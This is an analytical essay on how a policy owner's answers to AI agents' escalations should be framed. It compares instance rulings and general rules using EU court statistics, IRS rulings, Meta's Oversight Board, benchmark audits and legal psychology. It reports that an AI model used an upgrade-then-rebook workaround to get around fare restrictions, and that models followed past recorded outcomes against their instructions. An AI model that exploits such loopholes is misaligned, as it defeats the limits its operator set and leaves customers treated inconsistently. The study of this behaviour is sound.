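The demand on the owner's time also depends on how many agents need it at once. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model a group of agents that share one person. In their opening example, two coding agents pause at the same moment. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other needs to know whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

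Each agent in the model lacks one piece of information. In each period it can search records for the information, do work that doesn't depend on it, or ask the person and keep working while it waits for an answer. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. If a search succeeds before the person answers, the agent withdraws its question. The aim is to minimize the combined burden of task delays, searching, interrupting the person, and the time the person spends answering.

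Repeated searching gets less worthwhile. Let $p$ be the probability that the records contain the information, and $\alpha$ the probability that a single search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p\,(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

If both $p$ and $\alpha$ are one half, the first search succeeds 25% of the time. The chance falls to about 17% after one failure and 10% after two, because each failure makes it more likely that there is nothing to find. After enough failures, the agent does better to ask than to search again.

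For a policy owner, the records would include earlier answers. A general answer raises $p$ for every later agent whose question it covers, while a bare "yes" about Rossi's booking hardly raises it. This extends Wang and colleagues' model, in which each answer resolves only one task. If five agents ask about upgraded tickets, the person answers five times. Their model therefore treats every answer as an instance ruling when it counts workload, and it would undervalue a question whose answer could resolve several tasks.

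In the model, an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, since it loses nothing by waiting. Rossi's agent could ask about the upgrade, then check for flown segments and price the new cabin while it waits. Which question to answer first depends on all the questions waiting, and Wang and colleagues show that no priority score computed separately for each agent can always give the best order. An airline would therefore do better to manage one queue for the owner than to let each agent set the urgency of its own question.

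Their method for setting the order estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. Across 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, it came within 0.07% of the lowest possible total of working time, delays and searches on average, and that total was 18% to 31% lower than under three common rules for when to ask. The person's working time is only part of the total, so these figures don't show how much of it the method saved. In the model, every answer is also correct and takes the same amount of time. A careful general answer would probably take longer than a quick ruling, and the other agents would have to wait while the owner wrote it.

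### Do specific rulings bring more questions?

In Wang and colleagues' model, the person's answers don't affect how many questions arrive later. But Davies thinks the EU's Court of Justice creates much of its own workload by deciding the details of cases.

Davies argues that if interpreting EU law includes assessing the facts, any new set of facts can raise a new question for the Court. The number of possible references is then almost as large as the number of disputes in which EU law matters. He found that free-movement cases mostly apply the same few simple principles, and he calls them a "repetitive stream". In customs law, the Court has considered whether a collarless cotton shirt with three buttons and pictures of sheep counts as nightwear or leisure wear. Such references are also slow to handle because the judges have to study the facts closely.

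The Court's defenders reply that national judges ask concrete questions and expect concrete answers. Davies thinks the Court's own answers prompt those questions. When the Court weighs the facts, national judges reasonably conclude that this is its job, so they send it the next set of facts too.

He also doubts that speeding up the Court would solve the problem. Lower courts can choose whether to refer a question, and they hold back partly because a reference takes time and money. If answers came sooner, more courts would refer questions, until the Court was overloaded again.

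The Court of Justice took on more references in 2025 than it closed. National courts sent 645 that year, according to *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*, a commentary by Gaudissart, the Court's deputy registrar. The Court kept 580, the highest number in five years, and passed 65 to the General Court, the EU's lower court. It closed 561 and had 772 pending at the end of the year, which is more than 16 months' work at that rate. A reference took 16.9 months on average, down slightly from 17.2 in 2024.

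Some of the details fit Davies's account. Gaudissart reports that Advocates General gave opinions in 31% of the cases closed in 2025, down from 39% the year before, and attributes this mainly to a lack of "genuinely new points of law". The Court can also reply with a short reasoned order when its case law already makes the answer clear. Davies doubted in 2004 that these orders would help much. In 2025, they closed at most 12% of references, because that figure also includes orders rejecting inadmissible questions.

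### Moving the repetitive questions elsewhere

Since October 2024, the General Court has answered references in six areas, which include value added tax, customs, tariff classification and compensation for air passengers. The Court of Justice proposed these areas because they rarely raise questions of principle and already have plenty of case law. They cover Davies's pyjamas, and also the bird strikes and unruly passengers that Bobek thought raised no new question of interpretation. National courts still sent the General Court 65 new references in 2025, including 24 on value added tax and 18 on passenger compensation, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court*.

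An organization could copy this by sending routine escalations to a deputy. The policy owner would then have fewer questions to answer, although the organization might spend just as much time on them overall. Someone would also have to sort the questions, because some that look routine aren't. The Court of Justice checks every reference on arrival. Of the 76 it checked in 2025, it kept nine because they also raised wider issues or fell partly outside the six areas.

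The General Court's average so far is much shorter, at 10.9 months for references decided by judgment, but it covers only five cases, all simple enough to decide without a hearing or an Advocate General's opinion. The comparison with 16.9 months is also unfair because the General Court could not receive references before October 2024, so a case that takes two years could not yet appear in its average.

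Davies predicted that faster answers would attract more questions. In the first year, the General Court received fewer references than the reform's planners had estimated. This is weak evidence against his prediction, because national courts had little time to learn how quickly the General Court would answer.

### Or did EU law simply grow?

The Court may have more work because there is more EU law and more countries whose courts can ask about it. Ovádek, in *Judicial Proceedings in the European Union*, a site that tracks EU court cases, finds that references have risen over time in most countries and that each country's total is related to how long it has been a member. Both findings fit this explanation, but they also fit Davies's, because courts that have been in the system longer have had more time to learn that the Court will decide the facts.

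Recent references fit neither explanation well. Italian courts sent 110 in 2025, half of them in February, and Gaudissart attributes this largely to a wave of migrants' legal challenges to removal measures. The courts wanted to know what makes a country a "safe country of origin" under a directive from 2013. More than half of the 63 Polish references concerned consumer directives from 1993 and 2008, so the law was not new in either country. Many Italian courts ran into the same unclear phrase at once, and each had reason to ask before the first reference could be answered, which can explain the Italian references without overly specific rulings. A clear general answer is especially valuable in that situation, if it comes early.

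National trends differ too. The tables that accompany Gaudissart's commentary, in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*, show 106 German references in 2021 and 61 in 2025, or 82 including the 21 that went to the General Court. The same EU law applied in Germany and Italy, so its growth can't explain both the fall in Germany and the sharp rise in Italy.

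The same tables show that in 2025 the Court registered four references on the free movement of goods and 22 on services, out of 580. These figures are awkward for Davies, who found the Court at its most specific in free-movement law, above all on goods and services. If he is right, references there should have kept coming. Detailed EU legislation may have moved many of these disputes under other headings. The Court may also have eventually decided enough particular cases for national judges to manage without it. If so, specific rulings take a lot of the Court's time at first but add up to usable guidance in the end, much as common lawyers expect.

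The Court's figures don't separate specific answers from general ones, so they can't show how much of the workload Davies's spiral explains. The growth of EU law and waves of litigation probably account for much of the total. Davies is more convincing on the narrower point that a ruling tied to one set of facts doesn't settle cases with different facts.

That point applies to the airline without any theory of how judges respond to the Court. The agent also lacks the lower courts' reason to hold back, because it can send a question in seconds, with almost no effort, to an owner who may reply within minutes.

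The airline could make its agent ask less often. Wang and colleagues mention the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules whose thresholds can change when staff are short. A higher threshold would shorten the owner's queue immediately, but the agent would have to guess or refuse in cases it would otherwise have escalated.

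## Which design treats like cases alike?

Without an answer from the policy owner, an agent may treat the same customer differently each time. Cao audited runs from two parts of *τ²-Bench*, in which GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each served all 50 simulated airline customers and all 114 simulated shop customers four times. Cao first read both policies clause by clause for points they leave open, then checked the records of failed runs to see whether the agent had relied on one of those points.

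Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on an ambiguous clause. The models succeeded in 37% of their runs on these tasks, compared with 51% on the rest, and their results varied more between runs. For each model and task, Cao calculated the variance of the four results, which is zero if all four agree and 0.25 if they split evenly. The variance averaged 0.110 on the ambiguous tasks and 0.068 on the others.

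Part of that gap may come from how Cao picked the tasks. Cao confirmed an ambiguity only on tasks with at least one failed run, while the other 43 may include tasks that every model passed every time. The scores also measure whether the agent produced the benchmark's expected result, so they can miss differences in how it treated customers. In Task 27, a customer complains about a delayed flight, and it is unclear whether he can get a compensation certificate without changing his booking. All twelve runs scored zero, so the variance is zero. But GPT-5 changed his flights and gave him $150 in one run and gave him nothing in its other three, and Mistral gave him $50 in one run.

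The models also interpreted the policy inconsistently. The policy lists four conditions under which a customer can cancel. In one run of Task 29, GPT-5 treated these as conditions for cancelling at all, and in another it treated them as conditions for getting a refund.

Ambiguity affected none of the shop's 114 tasks. Cao found two gaps in the shop's policy. One is whether a failed attempt to change an order uses up the single change the policy allows. The shop's software makes both gaps harmless, because it rejects further changes after the first one goes through. The airline's software leaves more of its policy unchecked, but that policy is also more complicated, and Cao accepts that two examples can't show which difference matters. Still, if software can enforce one outcome for everybody, the owner may not need to answer the question.

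### Two customers, one clause

Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks for the benchmark's 2026 successor, *τ³-Bench*, including all seven that Cao had identified. Each revision changed a customer's instructions or the expected actions, without changing a character of the airline's policy. In effect, Sierra dealt with the unclear clauses case by case.

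Two of the rulings seem to contradict each other. In the new version of Task 32, Ivan Rossi asks to upgrade first and then change the flights, and the benchmark requires the agent to do both. In Task 45, a customer with a basic-economy ticket and a family emergency asks for a full refund, then a different flight, then insurance, and the agent has to refuse all three. Cao sees these as opposite answers to the same question and concludes that one sentence in the policy would work better than case-by-case fixes.

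But the new Task 45 doesn't answer the question, because Sierra instructed its simulated customer not to upgrade under any circumstances. The ticket stays basic economy, so the agent has to refuse the flight change whatever the rule about upgraded tickets is. Elsewhere in the audit, Cao calls the policy gap in Task 45 "untested rather than resolved", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Sierra took opposite positions on it.

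The 2025 versions conflict more clearly. In Task 32, Rossi was willing to upgrade but didn't ask, and to pass, the agent had to upgrade him and then move the flight. The customer in Task 45 was apparently willing too, since in one run GPT-5 proposed an upgrade and carried out the whole sequence. The benchmark marked that run as a failure.

Cao's proposed sentence bars the agent from suggesting an upgrade as a way around a restriction unless the customer explicitly requests one. Both new rulings fit this sentence, because Rossi requests the upgrade and the other customer refuses it. The rulings may therefore be consistent, even though they don't give a reason.

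However, more than one rule could explain them. "A ticket belongs to the cabin it is in now" also fits both, because Rossi's ticket becomes economy and the other customer's never does. Claude Opus 4.5 had found the same workaround in testing, upgrading first and changing the flight afterwards. Anthropic then tried a stricter rule, adding that the policy was meant to prevent any path to a modification, and the model stopped using such workarounds. The table applies each rule to three customers who want to change a basic-economy flight.

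| Customer | "A ticket belongs to the cabin it is in now" | Cao's sentence | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks to upgrade first (new Task 32) | Upgrade, then move the flight | Upgrade, then move the flight | Refuse to move the flight |
| Rejects any upgrade (new Task 45) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Hasn't mentioned an upgrade but would accept one | May suggest the upgrade, then move the flight | Don't suggest it, so refuse | Refuse |

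Sierra's two rulings are inconsistent with Anthropic's rule, at least for customers who ask for the upgrade. They don't settle how to treat the customer in the last row. That customer is probably the most common of the three, since few passengers know that an upgrade might let them change flights.

### Does one sentence beat many fixes?

Cao is right that a sentence in the policy covers future customers, whereas someone has to repeat a fix to one task whenever the same clause causes trouble again. Anthropic's result also suggests that a single sentence can make an agent behave consistently. The report is brief, gives no figures and comes from the model's own developer, but it describes the change Cao recommends.

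Cao's own sentence has less support. Cao worked out on paper that it gives the expected outcomes in Tasks 32 and 45 but reports no new runs using it, and some agents might still disagree about what it allows. Kimi-K2-Thinking refused Rossi because it interpreted the policy to mean that the ban on changing flights still applied after an upgrade. Cao's sentence restricts only what the agent may suggest. It implies that the agent can change the flight once the customer has asked for the upgrade, but it doesn't state this, so a model that interprets the policy as Kimi did could still refuse.

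The word "explicitly" is another weak point. Cao proposes a matching sentence for a second workaround, in which the agent cancels a booking it can't change and makes a new one. Under this sentence, the agent should not suggest the workaround unless the customer explicitly requests it. In Task 29, the customer wants to fly to a different New York airport, and the new version expects the agent to cancel and rebook. To fit this outcome, Cao allows the agent to offer the workaround when the customer's request implies it. This already stretches the rule on one of the four tasks the two sentences were written for. The policy owner would have to stretch the rule too, or return to ruling on cases.

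A rule can also apply evenly and still separate customers whom the airline might want to treat alike. Suppose two passengers hold the same basic-economy ticket and would both pay for an upgrade, but only one has read about the trick online and asks for it. Under Cao's sentence, only that passenger gets the new flight. The airline might be happy with that, since it keeps the restriction in place for most customers without forbidding anything the policy allows. It might also think it unfair to reward people for knowing the rules. To judge whether the two cases are alike, someone has to decide whether asking for the upgrade is a relevant difference.

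Sierra's rulings lacked that decision, and a few words could have supplied it. "Yes, because he asked for the upgrade himself" and "Yes, because the ticket is now economy" both allow Rossi's change, but they lead to different treatment of a passenger who hasn't asked. A policy owner usually has a reason in mind when ruling, and writing it down takes a few seconds. The agent can learn the wrong rule from a bare "yes" even when that answer is right for Rossi, whereas a colleague can see and correct a mistaken reason if it is written down.

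The people who fix a benchmark are an imperfect analogy for a policy owner. They write the customers as well as the expected outcomes, so they could remove an awkward question by making the customer refuse an upgrade, while a policy owner has to deal with real customers. The fixes also had no single author. Barres and colleagues credit many of them to outside contributors, including Amazon and Anthropic, and Anthropic's own models are among those scored on the benchmark.

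Some of the expected outcomes were errors rather than considered rulings. Of the 50 original airline tasks from 2024, 24 have known faults such as incorrect answer keys, according to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*. The three models in Cao's audit date from 2025, and newer ones may agree more often. Even if they always agreed, their shared reading of the policy might not be the one the airline wants.

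### How a ruling becomes a precedent

Courts have long treated decisions in single cases as *precedents*, which guide later decisions. A judge finds an earlier case that resembles the new one and works out which of its facts led to the result. If the new case shares those facts, the judge follows the earlier decision. If the new case differs in a way that matters, the judge *distinguishes* the earlier decision, which means declining to follow it without calling it wrong. A judge can also extend a decision by *analogy* to a case with different facts when the same reason applies to both.

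Suppose the airline's policy owner rules, "Yes for this booking, because the tickets will be economy by the time you move the flight." The next customer makes the same request, but one passenger has already flown the first leg. The agent should treat this case differently from Rossi's, because the airline's policy doesn't allow a cabin change on a partly flown trip. Another customer wants to fly a day later. The agent should follow the ruling, because its reason doesn't depend on the date. A third wants to upgrade to business class and cancel for a refund. The agent could extend the reason to refunds by analogy, but a careful agent would return the case to the owner.

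An instance ruling therefore only delays when the agent must apply the policy itself. The owner applies the policy to Rossi, but the agent has to decide whether each later customer is similar enough to him for the same ruling to apply.

### What language models do with past decisions

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested how well language models handle such comparisons. They gave models a written policy, a request for something like a refund or a warranty repair, and three past cases, then changed either the facts of those cases or their recorded outcomes. The main experiment used 65 requests under paraphrased versions of nine real policies, including those of Steam, Airbnb and Southwest Airlines. Each request was a close call, meaning that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved it in some of four tries and denied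 it in others.

One customer had bought a cooperative game nine days earlier on Steam, an online shop for computer games, and had played it for three hours. An update had then removed the online mode that the shop had advertised. Steam promises refunds within 14 days for games played for under two hours and decides other requests at its discretion. The past cases involved the same complaint, but each differed in a way that should matter. In the first, the customer wanted a refund for in-game currency, which Steam's policy excludes. In the second, the customer had a cheating ban, which cancels the right to a refund. In the third, the customer had owned the game for 200 days and played it for 120 hours.

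When the three cases were recorded as denials, DeepSeek did not approve the new request in any of six tries. When the researchers changed the records to approvals, it approved the request all six times, and one of its explanations cited "similar past cases". A lawyer would have distinguished those cases from the new request or suspected a mistake in the records.

Across all 65 requests, changing the recorded outcomes of past cases from denials to approvals raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 41.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31.3 to 52.0) when those cases were near-copies of the request. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the increase was 32.7 points. The models had instructions to decide by applying the written criteria to the facts of the request.

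The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When Yao and colleagues left out the outcomes, DeepSeek approved a request 26.2 points less often alongside cases that deserved approval than alongside cases that deserved denial. The request may have looked weaker beside stronger ones. To check whether this comparison made DeepSeek's decisions more accurate, three people judged 40 of the requests from the policy alone. The effect was about as large on requests they would approve as on those they would deny, so the comparison was not simply correcting DeepSeek's mistakes.

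These effects can make an agent inconsistent even if every record is correct. DeepSeek approved 44.1% of requests when they appeared alongside three correctly approved cases, but only 28.7% of the same requests, under the same policies, when they appeared alongside three correctly denied cases. A customer's chances would therefore depend partly on which past cases the search returned.

DeepSeek gave less weight to less similar cases. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing their outcomes shifted the approval rate by only 9.0 points, and the interval reached zero. Precedent should work roughly this way, but in the Steam example, the past cases that looked most similar to the new one still differed from it in decisive ways.

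*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related mistake in 13 open models. After the models correctly acted on an item whose restriction had been lifted, they became more likely to act on a similar item that was still restricted. Stating each item's status removed most of the effect.

The experiment by Yao and colleagues provides little evidence about rulings with reasons, because its records held only the facts and the outcome. It also concentrated on close calls, and the effects on clearer requests were small or uncertain, but the cases an agent escalates are mostly close calls. Precedents can work well when their outcomes are right. Yao and colleagues cite Chen and Zhang (2025), who found that past decisions led to more accurate judgements than high-level rules in most of the communities they studied. Those judgements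 were subjective, and a good rule for such judgements may be hard to write down.

### Tax rulings

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) avoids many of these problems by not treating its instance rulings as precedents. It gives taxpayers two main kinds of answer. A *revenue ruling* is a published interpretation that anyone in the same position can use, while a *private letter ruling* applies the tax laws to one taxpayer's facts. For example, a company planning a merger can ask for a letter ruling before committing to the deal.

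According to *Understanding IRS Guidance Primer*, a letter ruling binds the IRS only if the taxpayer described the transaction fully and accurately and then carried it out as described. Other taxpayers and IRS staff may not rely on it as precedent. The airline could attach the same conditions to a ruling on Rossi's booking. If the agent had wrongly told the owner that nobody had flown yet, the owner's "yes" would no longer apply.

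A letter ruling binds the IRS in only one case, so the IRS can answer without working out how the answer would affect everyone else. But two companies with identical plans may be treated differently if only one of them asks. The IRS tries to limit this. Its *32.3.1 Forms of Advice* (2011), part of the manual for its lawyers, lists consistent administration of the tax laws as one purpose of answering taxpayers' questions, and its *32.3.2 Letter Rulings* requires offices to coordinate when a request raises issues for more than one of them. The IRS can also remove the personal details from a letter ruling and publish it as a revenue ruling, so that the answer applies to all taxpayers.

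A ban on precedent doesn't stop people from learning from other people's rulings. Under US law, only the taxpayer who received a letter ruling may cite it, with a minor exception, as the Journal of Accountancy explains. Wood, a San Francisco tax lawyer, still expected most taxpayers to keep reading and relying on letter rulings, and most advisers to encourage them. An AI agent would probably also rely on earlier rulings if it could see them. DeepSeek followed recorded outcomes even though its instructions were to apply the written criteria. If the airline wants a ruling to apply to only one case, keeping it out of the agent's later conversations would be safer than telling the agent to ignore it.

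Published rulings bind the IRS more tightly. CFO's *IRS Not Permitted to Argue Against Its Own Guidance* (2002) reports that in the Rauenhorst case, the court didn't let the IRS argue against one of its own revenue rulings, which it had not revoked. But the IRS can revoke a revenue ruling, even retroactively. The Journal of Accountancy describes a case in which a court confirmed this power, on the ground that a taxpayer shouldn't pay too little tax because the IRS once misread the law. A general answer treats people alike only while it stays in force. If the airline's policy owner withdraws the rule about upgraded tickets, someone has to decide what happens to passengers who have already paid for an upgrade so they could change their flights.

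The IRS has also divided work between its local and national offices, much as an agent and a policy owner might. Under an older procedure, set out in Tax Notes' *RULINGS; DETERMINATION LETTERS; CLOSING ARGREEMENTS*, local directors could apply published rulings and other clearly established rules to a taxpayer's facts, but they could not decide novel issues. Each ruling the national office published therefore let local offices answer more questions themselves, unlike a letter ruling for one taxpayer. The New York State Bar Association's *Report on Modification of Ruling Procedures and Other Taxpayer Guidance Programs* (1989) urged the IRS to move staff time from letter rulings to other forms of guidance, without giving up letter rulings altogether.

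### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, extends some rulings on individual cases to other cases. Its Oversight Board, an independent body, reviews the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that Meta has to implement the Board's decision on a post. In its most thorough reviews, the Board also makes recommendations. Separately, it gives *policy advisory opinions* on Meta's content policies rather than a particular post.

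According to Meta's *Oversight Board cases*, Meta applies a case decision to "identical content with parallel context" when this is technically and operationally possible. It first uses the decision to define identical content, such as other posts with an image that the Board wants removed. It then defines parallel context, such as sharing the image with the same sentiment. The decision would therefore not apply to someone who posts the image to condemn it.

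This is a narrow form of precedent. Software can find copies of an image, but judging sentiment is harder, and Meta, not the Board, decides how closely another post has to match. Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, but doesn't give the number of posts to which Meta extended case decisions. That count would show how much each ruling achieves beyond the post that prompted it. A useful version would also include the posts that Meta considered but found too different for the ruling to cover.

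The Board's advisory opinions are more like general answers. Turner describes a forthcoming one on Meta's plan to introduce Community Notes, a feature that lets users add context to public posts, in more countries. The Board will advise Meta on which factors to consider and how to weigh them. That could help with many countries at once, but two careful people could still weigh the factors differently.

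The Cato Institute's *Oversight Board's Mixed Bag Decisions* criticises the Board's case decisions for a "limited and inconsistent view of free expression". Cato is a libertarian think tank that favours fewer limits on speech, so part of its complaint is about the outcomes. But a body that rules on one post at a time is open to the charge of inconsistency, because readers can compare any two decisions and disagree about whether the difference between them matters.

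The airline could copy Meta's method and extend the ruling on Rossi to matching bookings. It would have to define a match, perhaps as an unused basic-economy booking whose customer asks to upgrade and then wants another flight on the same route. The agent could check most of this in the booking record. But Meta can work out what counts as a match from a written decision. If the owner had replied only "Yes, go ahead", the airline would have to make up the criteria itself.

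## Does an owner judge better with a case in view?

People sometimes endorse a principle in general terms and then decide against it when they have a case in front of them, a pattern researchers call the *abstract/concrete paradox*. Asked whether customers can get round the basic-economy restrictions by upgrading first, the airline's policy owner might say no, because the restrictions would then mean little. Asked about a passenger who needs to reach a dying parent and will gladly pay for economy, the same owner might allow it.

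### Judges with and without a claimant

In experiments in Brazil, Noel Struchiner and colleagues found the paradox in legal decisions by both professional judges and lay people. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues repeated the work in Poland with 72 judges, 183 law students and 86 other undergraduates (*Do Formalist Judges Abide By Their Abstract Principles?*, 2021). Each participant read four short disputes between an individual and a public authority and said whether a court should annul the authority's decision. In three of them, applying a clear rule could lead to an unwelcome result. The fourth was about whether the state may protect human dignity by stopping people from making choices that seem to harm them.

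Each participant got all four disputes in one of three versions, assigned at random. In the dispute about medicines, the state pays for drugs on an official list, and for other drugs only if the health minister agrees. Participants who got the general version were asked whether courts should annul the minister's refusals when people need the drug to be cured. The middle version described an unnamed woman who needed an expensive unlisted drug, couldn't afford it, and sued when the minister refused. The most concrete version added her name, her age, where she lived, and the names of the disease and the drug.

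The researchers estimated that participants sided with the individual 36% of the time in the general version, 44% in the middle version and 48% in the most concrete one. The odds of doing so were 1.64 times as high in the most concrete version as in the general one.

Legal training did not seem to reduce the effect of concreteness. The data were about 193 times more likely if the effect was the same for judges, students and lay people than if it differed between them. The results for judges alone are a weaker test because they are noisy, with only about 24 judges per version. Among them, the difference between the general and middle versions was statistically significant, but the difference between the general and most concrete versions was not (p = 0.10).

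Bystranowski and colleagues chose Poland because its judges have a reputation for following the literal text, whereas Brazilian judges are known for departing from it when justice seems to require it. A survey of 133 law graduates in the two countries, most of them academics, supported the contrast. The effect was no smaller in Poland, which suggests that a habit of following the text doesn't protect judges from it, although the comparison is much less conclusive for legal professionals alone than for all participants. Telling a policy owner to stick to the wording may therefore not be enough to make their general and case-specific answers agree.

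An experiment by Lewinsohn-Zamir, Ritov and Kogut, described by Bystranowski and colleagues, is closer to the owner's choice. Some undergraduates acted as policy-makers and chose a remedy for all future disputes of one type. Others decided a single dispute between named parties. The second group consistently chose remedies easier on the person who had caused the harm.

Other studies, though, found that people punish an identified wrongdoer more harshly than an unidentified one, so seeing a particular person doesn't always make people lenient. The airline's owner might say yes to the passenger with the dying parent and no to one who boasts about finding the upgrade trick online, even though both hold the same ticket and offer the same money.

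Critics often object that experiments like these use short written stories with nothing at stake. The short written format matters less here, because an owner answering an escalation also reads a short written account of somebody else's problem. But most of the Polish judges were working outside their own field, whereas an owner should know the policy well.

The Polish study also compared different people, so it can't show how often one person would give conflicting answers. In the Brazilian research, legally trained participants who considered the general and particular versions together preferred to answer them consistently, but an owner who sees only one version isn't prompted to compare the two.

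### Which answer is the mistake?

Someone can answer the general question and the specific case differently and be right both times. The general question about medicines doesn't mention money, but the unnamed woman couldn't afford her drug. A person could consistently think that courts should usually respect the minister's refusals but should help patients who have no other way to pay. The middle version introduces facts of this kind and accounts for eight of the twelve percentage points between the general and most concrete versions. Names and home towns, which have no legal relevance, account for the other four. Deleting the customer's name from an escalation is sensible but probably wouldn't remove most of the difference.

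A general answer can also mislead. In a study of punishment that Bystranowski and colleagues cite, people endorsed both deterrence and just deserts as reasons to punish. When they sentenced a particular offender, they responded to the seriousness of the crime but hardly at all to the chance of catching such offenders, which should matter a great deal if the aim is deterrence. The airline's policy owner might likewise sincerely tell the agent to weigh fairness to the customer against lost revenue but never consider revenue when ruling on a booking, so the agent would follow a principle that the owner doesn't apply.

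### What one case does to a rule

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, praised the common law because "it decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards." The usual defence of this method is that a judge who can see whom a rule affects will understand its consequences better. Schauer (2006), in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, argues that the case in front of a judge is more likely to distort the rule than to improve it.

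His argument is that a rule governs many future cases, so its author has to estimate what those cases will be like. People tend to overestimate how common something is when an example comes easily to mind (the *availability heuristic*), and no example comes to mind more easily than the case being decided. That case also acts as an *anchor*, a starting point from which people adjust too little even when warned about it. Finally, because the judge also has to decide the case, the judge wants to get it right and so is drawn to whatever rule produces that result, even if the rule will work badly in later cases.

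One of Schauer's examples is *Kumho Tire* (1999), in which the Supreme Court considered how judges should screen expert witnesses. The expert in the case blamed a manufacturing or design defect for the failure of a tyre that was bald and had been badly repaired several times. Schauer thinks the Court wrote a rule for bogus experts without serious data on how common they are. He admits that his examples may be unrepresentative and offers them only to show that the distortion can happen.

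Schauer's argument fits a policy owner rather well. Courts complicate it because they revisit their rules as new cases arrive, but he notes that in families and private associations a single event often prompts a rule. An escalation from the airline's agent is such an event.

I find one step of the argument weak.

Schauer says that the psychological research already accounts for the useful information in a vivid example, and that what remains is distortion. But much of that research is about estimating frequencies, such as the chance of a hurricane in the next ten years. A rule's author can also learn from a case that a problem exists. Until Rossi asks for a nonstop flight, the owner may not know that the booking software accepts a new cabin and new flights in a single call. That is worth knowing however unusual Rossi's booking is.

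Not all legal scholars went as far as Schauer. Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, finds his account of the biases very persuasive but suggests that his overall verdict on the common law may be too harsh. Rachlinski contrasts courts, which build law one dispute at a time, with legislatures, which build it from the top down.

Schauer concedes that someone who writes a rule with no case to decide will still imagine or remember one, and that it may be just as untypical as a real case. He suspects that real cases distort more, partly because someone has to resolve them, but he presents this as a hypothesis for others to test. The Polish experiment doesn't test it, because the participants decided disputes and wrote no rules. Some experiments by Wistrich and colleagues, which Bystranowski and colleagues also describe, come closer to testing it. In them, legally irrelevant facts about a defendant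 changed how professional judges interpreted a general rule.

### Deciding less

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends *judicial minimalism*. He writes in *One Case at a Time* (1999) that a minimalist court "settles the case before it, but it leaves many things undecided" (quoted in Schauer). Sunstein thinks this usually makes sense for complex constitutional issues that divide the country. The worry is that a court can't foresee everything a broad rule will affect. Felix Frankfurter, later a Supreme Court justice, complained in 1924 that judges who treat facts abstractly reach "sterile conclusions".

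Minimalism also limits the damage from an owner's mistake when an AI agent applies the answer. Wrongly letting Rossi change his flight costs the airline a little money on one booking, but the agent can repeat a mistaken general answer in every conversation that afternoon.

Schauer's practical advice is close to Sunstein's, although he trusts cases less. He suggests that courts wait until they have seen several examples of a problem before setting a rule, and decide the early ones narrowly, giving narrow reasons or none. An owner who followed this advice would rule on the first few upgraded tickets and write the rule later.

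But while the owner leaves the general question undecided, the agent has to return every similar case or guess. Agents may also apply narrow rulings more broadly than the owner intended, since language models rely on recorded outcomes even when instructed to apply the written criteria. And waiting only partly corrects the distortion because, as Schauer notes, the first case may shape how people see later ones.

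His suggestion of giving no reasons suits an owner less well than a court. A court's published reasons start to constrain other courts immediately, but an owner can write down a reason and keep it from the agent until there are enough cases to test it.

### One answer, two wrong results

A general answer will get some cases wrong however many the owner has seen, because it relies on a feature that only roughly matches its purpose. Schauer's example is a US law against insider trading that restricts quick resales by anyone who owns more than 10% of a company's shares. The law is *under-inclusive* because it doesn't cover an insider who owns 9.99%, and *over-inclusive* because it restricts an owner of 10.01% who has no inside information.

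The same happens with "A ticket belongs to the cabin it is in now." Suppose that the airline's purpose is to give flexibility to customers who pay for it and to nobody else. These two customers are invented:

- *Wrongly permitted.* A man upgrades to economy, moves his flight, and asks the next day to go back to basic economy. If the airline refunds the difference in price, he has changed a basic-economy flight for nothing.
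- *Wrongly forbidden.* A woman paid for economy, but an agent moved her booking to basic economy by mistake. Economy on her flight has since sold out, so nobody can move her back, and the answer bars her from switching to a flight that still has seats.

As a permission to change flights, the answer is too broad in the man's case and too narrow in the woman's. Neither customer resembles Rossi, so an owner who wrote the answer with only Rossi in mind would probably have thought of neither. An owner who started from the woman's complaint might have written, "A ticket belongs to the cabin the customer paid for." That would help her and Rossi, but the man could still use his trick, because he had paid for economy by the time he moved his flight.

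The owner could add an exception for each of them. Schauer warns against doing this too readily. A rule that gives the right result 99% of the time may be very good, but someone who sees only the other 1% will keep trying to fix it. Escalations give the owner this same view, because the agent handles the easy bookings without asking. Before amending the answer, the owner should find out how many customers it has served properly.

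Some mistakes will never reach the owner. Schauer points out that when a court sets a clear but mistaken rule, people have less reason to litigate the cases it plainly covers, so the court gets fewer chances to correct it. Similarly, the agent has no reason to escalate the man's request, because the policy and the owner's answer allow every step. He won't complain either, but the woman will. The owner is therefore likely to hear more about wrongful refusals than about wrongful permissions, and amending the rule in response to complaints will tend to loosen it. A low number of returned cases is a sign that the owner's answer is clear, but the answer may still be wrong.

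### How much thought a rule deserves

Whether it is worth looking for such cases in advance depends largely on how often the question comes up. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares two kinds of legal command. A *rule*, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, has its content set before anyone acts. A *standard*, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets much of its content afterwards, when someone judges what a driver did. Rules typically take more effort to create than standards, but less to interpret and apply.

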